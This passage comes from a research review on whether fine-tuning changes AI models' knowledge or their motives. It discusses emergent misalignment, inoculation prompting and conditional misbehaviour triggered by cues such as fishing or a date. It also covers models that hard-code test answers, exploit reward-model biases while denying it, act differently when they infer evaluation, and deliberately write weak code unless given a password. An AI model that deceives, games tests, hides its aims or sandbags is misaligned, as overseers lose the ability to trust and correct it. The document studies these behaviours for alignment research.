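| Model | Increase in bad behaviour ($\Delta$) | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
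| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

General damage could explain part of Ministral's result. It is less likely to explain the results for Llama and Qwen3-32B, whose ability barely changed, although both wrote more incoherent answers, which the researchers excluded. Gemma-4-31B is the clearest case because its deception score rose by 0.425 while its ability and coherence hardly changed. Since models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of these questions, this is an increase of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect on misbehaviour.

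The measure of deception compares answers with a reference, so a model that had lost relevant knowledge could look more deceptive. Three general tests might not reveal this loss. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B, the other recent model, is hard to interpret because the training method changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of the model's 64 layers and may have had less effect on the model.

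#### The habit comes before the hostility

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that became broadly misaligned had first learned most of the insecure-coding task. They reproduced the misalignment in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models and saved copies during training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant broad misalignment. The average over the seven training runs that led to misalignment was also 93%. Stopping training at that point would produce a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved about as well as one trained on secure code.

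This worked less well for other training material. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after an average of only 39% of the task, and they could never avoid it while keeping 90% of what the model had learned. Only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code.

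Writing insecure code may also not count as knowledge in this experiment. GPT-4o could presumably already do it when asked, and training taught it to do so unasked, which is a propensity. Stopping training early therefore separates a narrow bad habit from a broad one, and is weaker evidence that motive can be separated from knowledge.

### Changing what an example implies

Inoculation prompting deliberately applies the idea behind the educational control. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, written in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English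 but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour gave no protection. On general tests of following instructions, models trained with the "evil assistant" prompt did not do significantly worse than those trained without it.

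One proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the training answer less surprising, so training has less to change. In the usual training method, the pressure to raise a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.95, the pressure falls from 0.99 to 0.05. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a character or a goal, so it fits the view that a model is only a probability distribution. The persona account also offers a reason why descriptions of malice work for insecure code, which contains no malicious words.

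Another experiment shows that what a model knows can affect how training changes its dispositions. Tan and colleagues taught the small model Qwen2.5-7B that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You are Bob". The instruction worked almost as well as an explicit request for Spanish, although it would have conveyed nothing to a model that hadn't learned the fact about Bob. The same approach worked less well with a character who used capitals.

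#### Learning to solve problems without learning to cheat

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that training can change ability without changing motive, the other half of a double dissociation. The researchers trained Qwen-2-7B, a small base model from 2024, on coding answers that all cheated by hard-coding the expected result of a visible test. The training prompts asked for code that worked on that test and failed on everything else. With two of the four prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original model and cheated less than a model trained on the same answers without the instruction.

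They got similar results in three other settings, and in two of these they measured the wanted skill and the unwanted behaviour separately. In one of the two, they taught Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user was always right. Most prompts saying that the user's answer was correct reduced the model's later tendency to agree with wrong answers, but also slightly reduced the skill. The effect depended on the exact wording, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

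Together with Domingues and colleagues' results, this looks like a double dissociation, in which one kind of training increases deception while ability stays nearly constant, and another increases ability without a matching increase in cheating. But the experiments used different models and tests, and measured different dispositions. The improvement in coding may also have come from learning to follow instructions and lay out code, which Wichers and colleagues think likely, rather than from new knowledge of programming. A stricter experiment would apply both kinds of training to one model and use the same two tests each time.

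Changing a disposition without side effects is difficult, even on purpose. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes attempts to give an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a bias about age, race or gender. Of 603 candidates, 163 showed the intended bias often enough and stayed within the limit on a comparison measure. Candidates with a stronger bias tended to be less capable or to write less naturally.

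#### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues found that misaligned behavior often returns in new situations after inoculation, which should not happen if inoculation has removed the motive. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data reached only 0.3%.

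Inoculated models behaved similarly. After training with the instruction to be malicious, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the system prompt told it to be direct and honest. The same system prompt had no such effect on the original model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring back the most of the suppressed behaviour produce internal activity closest to that produced by the inoculation prompt.

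Mixing in good examples also made the behaviour conditional. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they asked how to relieve boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. They also measured its truthfulness outside such contexts, and it matched the original model's. The model's knowledge apparently stayed constant, while its disposition changed only in some contexts.

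The persona account allows for a model that shows a wish to harm people only when someone mentions fishing, since a context can select a different Assistant. If the network itself had a single goal, that goal would more naturally appear across contexts, unless the network also had a reason to hide it. It is hard to see what reason it would have to hide a wish to harm people in every conversation that doesn't mention fishing.

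### Character or resemblance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that neither a character nor a goal is needed to explain emergent misalignment. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activity on its future training prompts and on 822 test prompts. Test prompts whose activity was closer to the training average drew more evil answers after training. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training. When they told the model to play an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference.

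Rewriting datasets in a new format reduced the misalignment they caused by 52.5% on average. Bad medical advice, for example, caused much less misalignment when written as code than as conversation. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for models trained on medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04).

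These results count against the idea of a single evil character that takes over whenever training suggests malice. They count less against an account with many characters, each tied to certain contexts, because a careless adviser and a saboteur could well have different internal signatures. Prompting a model to play a character also differs from training it to become one. Still, an account with enough characters could fit almost any pattern, whereas Li and colleagues predicted theirs before training. But their account does not easily explain the educational control, where the flawed code is the same and only the stated purpose differs. They would need to show that changing the purpose shifts the training prompts far enough to explain the different result.

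*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the persona account by intervening on Qwen2.5-14B, an older and fairly small model. Nadaf gave the model identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and found a few directions in its activity that tracked the difference. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

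The removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training examples demonstrated. Because giving bad advice is partly a matter of inclination, this is weaker evidence that skill and motive share a mechanism than it would be if the behaviour were pure skill. The educational control also failed in this model. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, and training on the same code presented as educational did so in 4.5% to 8.0%.

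The effect of training also depends on what the network has already learned. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training, applied to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training, made some more misaligned and others slightly safer. According to the persona account, a network must already associate flawed code with bad intentions before the code can serve as evidence of them, so a change of motive depends on earlier knowledge about people.

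### One goal and a list of biases

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tried to build a model in which knowledge and motive came from different stages of training. Both concerned the reward model, the program that scores an assistant's answers during post-training. Reward models can be biased, giving high scores to features that don't make an answer better. Anthropic later repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B. It first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, then rewarded it for exploiting biases and taught it to deny doing so.

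Suppose the documents say that reward models overrate recipes with chocolate and poems with a moral, and training rewards only the chocolate. If the model later starts adding morals to its poems, there are several steps from this to a goal:

1. The documents told the model that both features raise its score.
2. The rewards gave it practice with chocolate but none with morals, so a separate habit for each feature would not explain the morals.
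3. The two features have nothing in common except their effect on the score.
4. The model therefore seems to favour high scores, and to use what it read to work out how to get them.

On this interpretation, the model acquired one goal from the rewards and learned from the documents how to achieve it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* concludes from tests outside the training examples that the Llama model had acquired such a goal.

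The third step is open to doubt, because the features also appear together in the documents. If the documents describe AI systems that exploit all 52 biases, a model might learn that it is that kind of assistant and adopt the other habits without wanting a high score. A simpler explanation is that the network stores the biases together, so strengthening some strengthens the rest.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) gives some support to these rival explanations. It describes an add-on trained to make models report behaviours they have learned. With it, the Llama model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one it had never been directly taught, but it never said that it was aiming for high scores. This is weak evidence against a goal, because the add-on had learned to report one behaviour per model and the model had been trained to conceal its aim.

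The three views could be compared by convincing the model that developers had removed the bias towards morals, without training it on any poems. A model that wanted high scores should then stop adding morals to its poems. A model playing an assistant with a fixed set of habits should keep adding them, unless it also came to believe that such assistants had stopped. The view that there is only a distribution makes no prediction until someone specifies how the new text would affect the old probabilities. Testing the model's knowledge of the biases immediately before and after the rewards would also help. If that knowledge stayed the same while the exploitation increased, the rewards would have changed only the inclination.

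### Facts that bring a character with them

The case against clean separation starts with training that seems to concern only facts or vocabulary. After Betley and colleagues trained a model on archaic bird names, it also gave a different number of states for the United States. This fits the persona account, but the model's answers don't show whether it could still give the modern number in another character, so they don't test what it knew.

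In December 2025, the same researchers showed that facts could change a model's values as well. They wrote 90 questions and answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Each was harmless by itself, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1, the trained model said it was Hitler 31% of the time if a question asked for that format, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

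None of the 90 answers expressed an opinion about politics or violence, so the model must have drawn on what it already knew about Hitler, whose life the answers fit. These rates measure identity and misalignment, not ability, but there is little reason to think the model learned new facts about him. It learned which character to play in certain contexts, and it adopted that character's outlook along with his biography.

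In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. Changing only the date in the prompt would therefore give the model a piece of information and also change its apparent motive. This is a difficulty for the view that the network has stable goals. A defender of that view could say that the network's real aim was to play the Terminator correctly, and that it used the date to work out which one to play.

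#### Wrong answers in mathematics

Training a model on flawed mathematics can change its character as well as its competence. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, found that such training shifted character traits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar results for GPT-4o trained on incorrect answers in mathematics, science, law and five other fields. Every dataset caused significant misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. This small difference fits the persona account, because a person who confidently makes subtle mistakes may be trying to deceive, while someone who says that two and two make nine is more likely to be joking.

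Domingues and colleagues also measured ability. One of their flawed-mathematics datasets produced a $\Delta$ of 0.31 for deception, averaged over the eight models, even though the trained models gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. When they compared this dataset with others, they excluded arithmetic, which the training had directly affected, and used science and instruction-following instead.

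A speaker who answers 57 when the correct answer is 56 may have miscalculated or lied, and training on that answer rewards either. The experiment therefore never changed knowledge alone. To do that, developers could train a model on a character who sincerely believes and applies a false rule of arithmetic. If deception still increased, that would be better evidence that motive and knowledge can't be separated.

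### Descriptions that change behaviour

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by describing the new behaviour, without demonstrating it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin. Before this training, GPT-3 performed the chatbots' tasks correctly 2% of the time when asked to respond as them. Repeating the same descriptions didn't help, but accuracy rose above 2% once a tenth of the training examples were paraphrases. The main experiments used 300 wordings of each description.

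Larger models did better, and some could partly combine two facts. After reading that a company called Latent AI made Pangolin and that Pangolin answered in German, they sometimes replied in German when asked how Latent AI's chatbot would respond. The models were GPT-3 and the first version of LLaMA, which are now very old, so current models may not need the paraphrases. The researchers measured performance on the described tasks before and after training, which shows that behaviour changed but not whether general ability did.

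Hua and colleagues found the effect in a more recent model in 2025. They trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes about the kind of data a program uses) only when it is being evaluated. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

These results show that knowledge can change a propensity, but not that it changes a motive. The models may have favoured responding as the named assistant would throughout, and learned only what that involved. Similarly, a new employee who learns that the office speaks German on Fridays will speak German on Fridays, but their wish to fit in hasn't changed. This interpretation is the natural one if the network has its own goals. On the persona account, the network learned more about a character. Anyone who thinks there is only a distribution has to explain why paraphrases worked when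 repetition did not.

Descriptions of an assistant's values are harder to treat this way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding to pre-training synthetic documents in which AI systems face a difficult choice and behave well or badly. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), models that had read about aligned AIs became more aligned, models that had read about misaligned ones became less so, and the difference persisted through post-training. One could still say that such a model only wants to act as AIs do and has learned how they act, but if it pursues harmful aims in situations that none of the documents described, its belief about what AIs want affects its behaviour just as a motive would.

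## Whether post-training adds ability or changes how readily it is used

When fine-tuning, or post-training as a whole, changes a model's behaviour, the model may have learned something new or begun to use what it already had. According to the elicitation theory, a base model can already do most of what the finished assistant does, but seldom does it. Post-training would then change the model's inclinations and leave its abilities much as they were. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes the main counterargument, that post-training teaches specific skills. For instance, one mathematics dataset brought improvements with up to 14.3 million examples, although a rough industry norm is that 1 million prompts are enough for excellent post-training.

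Much of the dispute concerns reward training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks the attempts, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the model never solves a problem, it has no correct attempt to learn from, so it seems reward training can only make existing solutions more frequent.

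### Many attempts at one problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has only two problems, A and B, and reward training changes a model's chance of solving each in a single attempt:

| | Chance on A | Chance on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
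|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better with one attempt per problem but far worse with 256 attempts, because it can no longer solve B.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024. The reward-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

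Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would find the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. For school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but the results on code agree with them, and a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

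On two AIME problems, the base model also gave the trained model's solutions about the same probability per token as the more likely of its own solutions. But the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested, a small model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, outperformed its base model however many attempts they allowed. The elicitation theory is therefore too broad if it covers all post-training, and it is best supported for reward training.

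Training can add a capability even when the base model already solves a problem occasionally. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds when it tries. A base model that works on a problem and gets it wrong 98% of the time is trying and failing, so training that makes it reliable gives it a capability. The change is in inclination only if the base model failed because it wasn't trying.

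### When to reason and how

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked for the missing ingredient inside the network. They first sorted the sentences that trained models write while reasoning into between 5 and 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's activity that makes it write that sort of step. They then built a hybrid:

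1. The base model writes the solution while the trained model reads along.
2. If both would choose the same next token, the base model continues undisturbed.
3. If they differ, the trained model's activity shows which kind of step it would take there.
4. The researchers steer the base model towards that kind of step, and the base model chooses the words.

On school arithmetic, a 32-billion-parameter base model got 69.5% of the answers right, the hybrid 95.5% and the reward-trained model 97.2%, so the hybrid closed 94% of the gap. On harder problems it closed 60%. On average, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for the four reward-trained models, but only 11% for models that had learned from worked solutions. In the reward-trained pairs, steering was applied to only 5% to 12% of the tokens. In tests on two of these pairs, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share of the gap closed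 from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and steering in random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

This is good evidence that the base models could already take the individual steps. It is weaker evidence that they lacked only an inclination, because the trained model is used to identify where the base model is about to choose differently, and those are often the places where the base model is about to make a mistake. Knowing when to check a result is part of being good at mathematics, so a model that doesn't know when to check lacks some ability, not just the inclination to use it.

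*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the elicitation theory. It concludes that reward training improves arithmetic by changing the probabilities of the final outputs, while leaving the network's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

### Solutions the base model did not reach

Reward training can create ability, as it did in the networks that learned Go from random parameters. Several studies from 2026 suggest that it can also do so in language models, and that pass@k has understated the gains.

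Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model in training typically makes only eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, a reasonable estimate of its chance of success is 1/8. At that rate, its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 1.4 \times 10^{-15}$$

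Further training on a problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer kinds of solution. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 rounds on the same problems. Between the 5th and 20th rounds, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Presumably this made the wrong attempts less likely, which left more probability for everything else.

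Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one in a thousand chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the "new" solutions may therefore have been rare ones that became more common, and whether a solution counts as new depends on how many attempts the researchers ran.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, suggest why earlier studies disagreed. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then rewarded it for correct answers. Rewards on the rare digits at first raised the share of images it could classify within k attempts, but the share then fell as the network forgot the common digits. In language models, hard problems likewise did the most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them made it worse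 at easy ones. The gains are therefore visible in an unfamiliar domain, where there is little to forget, but forgetting can outweigh them in school mathematics, which the base model has already learned well.

A model may also reach a new solution by becoming more reliable at its parts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training builds complex solutions in this way from sub-tasks that the model can already solve. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then solves the whole problem about six times in a million. If training on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90%, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time:

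$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006 \qquad 0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The second model differs from the first only in being more reliable, but a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly classify the problem as unsolvable before training and easy afterwards.

Experiments on combining skills have given mixed results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, as in 2 × 7 + 3 = 17. After reward training, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and used arrangements of operations not seen in training. In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but gained nothing on problems that combined some of them, such as greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that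 needed a new strategy. The results may differ because Countdown repeats one kind of step, and *OMEGA* also found that skills combined better when they were conceptually close.

The length of training also matters. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that, with suitable training, models can suddenly begin to solve families of hard coding problems on which they had made no progress. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that such jumps occur in a simplified setting where the next level of difficulty is much harder than the last. The success rate stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly to mastery once it becomes noticeable. Researchers who stopped training during the flat period would conclude that the model couldn't learn the task.

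*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that developers should separate three operations that a single reward for correct answers now mixes: preserving rare but useful solutions, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones. Ordinary reward training mainly makes reliable solutions more frequent. The claim that it never does more is now hard to defend, but most of the experiments used small models, and those experiments can't show how far the much longer training of leading models has extended their abilities.

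### How much has to change

A different way to tell eliciting from teaching is to ask how much information a model takes in as it improves. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure this for training on examples with known answers. Just before the model trains on example $i$, they record $\ell_i$, the number of bits by which the correct answer surprises it. An answer with probability 1/32 costs 5 bits, and one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit. They then subtract $L$, the final model's average surprise on new examples, and add up the differences:

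$$\text{excess description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Suppose two models both start at 5 bits of surprise per answer and end at 0.5. The first drops to 1 bit after one example and 0.5 after two, so its total surprise above the final level is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5 bits. The second improves steadily over 2,000 examples, averaging 2.25 bits above the final level, for a total of about 4,500 bits. Although the two models start and end equally good, training apparently elicited an existing ability in the first and taught a new one to the second.

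A few bits can be enough because the model may only need to identify the task. If it can already follow any of 1,024 rules, learning which one applies removes 10 bits of uncertainty, and one well-chosen example may do it. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already had the ability, a single example was often enough to reach a large part of its best performance. Donoway and colleagues also tested models they knew had the ability, because they had first taught them to multiply using ordinary operator notation. A task that had previously shown the pattern of teaching then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the associated information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

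The number of parameters that training has to change supports a similar conclusion. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed as much as half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it, in a network with billions.

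Experiments on chess with very small models gave a contrasting result. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) left the networks unchanged and placed learned vectors, which need not correspond to any words, before the text. In a 70-million-parameter model, the prediction error on chess games fell from 2.99 with no vectors to 1.11 with 64 and 0.99 with 512. Because the full improvement required so many vectors, the paper suggests that the model had little chess ability to elicit, only some internal mechanisms that the vectors could use.

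Excess description length is a limited measure because it depends on the training method and captures improvement in prediction, not understanding. Donoway and colleagues' analysis also covers only training on examples with known answers, so it can't yet settle the argument about reward training.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write good code when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate the poor code of a much weaker model. They then trained it on a few good answers without the password, and it recovered most of its skill. These examples were far too few to teach programming, so the skill must have been in the weights already.

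The view that a model is only a conditional distribution can explain why a model writes good code only after a password, because the password is part of the context and makes good code likely. It has more trouble explaining an ability that no ordinary prompt brings out but that changing a hundred parameters restores. A second network could give the same poor answers to every ordinary prompt but need thousands of examples to improve, and the difference between the two networks would be in their weights.

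The difference could still be in the table, among very small probabilities. The first network might give correct answers a one-in-a-million chance and the second a one-in-a-trillion chance, and no practical test would distinguish them. The two distributions would then not be identical. But the table alone wouldn't explain why training on a few answers raises the probabilities of thousands of others together. That depends on which computations in the network the answers share.

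### What would count as a retained motive

When a behaviour returns after a few examples, that is much stronger evidence for a retained ability than for a retained motive, because abilities are often more complex. Someone who programs well after seeing five examples must have known how already, since five examples are too few to teach programming. Motives are often much simpler. A few examples could teach a model to always suggest the outdoor option, even if it had never favoured the outdoors before.

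Better evidence would be that the model recovers details the new examples don't contain. Suppose developers train a model to steer people outdoors, with arbitrary priorities such as gardens before riversides on weekdays and the reverse at weekends. They then train it until it stops doing this, and later show it a few conversations in which an assistant suggests lunch in a park. If the model starts recommending open-air cinemas and again prefers gardens on weekdays, the lunch examples can't have supplied the weekday rule. A control model that can follow the same rule but never had the preference should not behave this way after the same examples.

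Even this might show only that the model had retained information about its old priorities, and that the lunch examples gave it a new reason to act on them. If the motive had survived, it should have influenced the model in the meantime, for example when it chose between two equally good suggestions. It should also have led the model to find another garden when the usual one was closed. A third possibility is that the examples led the model to play a familiar character, such as a keen gardener.

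| What remained | Before the new examples | After them |
|---|---|---|
| The motive | Still tips close choices | Old priorities return, and the model finds new ways to serve them |
| Only the ability | Has no effect on close choices, though the model can describe the old priorities | The model favours only what the examples suggest |
| A character within reach | Affects choices when the context suggests the character | The character's unrelated traits return too, such as its tone and opinions |

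The same possibilities arise for emergent misalignment, the broad ill will that narrow training can produce. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour. Ordinary post-training uses about a million prompts, so most of what it taught the model must have survived the misalignment. The model may have kept its original motives, which the bad examples only overrode. It may have kept the ability to give helpful answers and learned afresh to favour them. Or the Assistant may have remained one of the characters the model could play, and a few hundred of the Assistant's typical answers were enough to make the model play it again.

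Other findings favour the character explanation. Emergent misalignment also occurred in models without safety training, so it can't consist only of undoing that training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment training in four open models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to the Assistant's identity. Steering a single feature could return a misaligned model's rate of bad answers almost to its original level. The features that controlled misalignment were linked to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on them did. Perhaps a network learns what villains are like from the pages, and the question-and-answer form leads it to portray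 the Assistant as one.

A motive could still have survived, because steering a feature could change what the network favours as well as which character it plays. A more direct test would be to give the same few hundred examples to an equally capable model that had never been trained to be helpful. If that model became helpful just as quickly, researchers would not need to suppose that the misaligned model had kept a motive. Researchers could also look for leftover misalignment in contexts that resemble the original bad examples, where Dubiński and colleagues found it after other remedies.

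Testing the model's other characters would also help. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models answer questionnaires while playing a range of people. It proposes that training on insecure code both moves the Assistant towards a darker character and damages the network's ability to keep characters distinct. If the harmless examples restored the Assistant's answers but the other characters remained less distinct than before, the model would not have returned to its original state.
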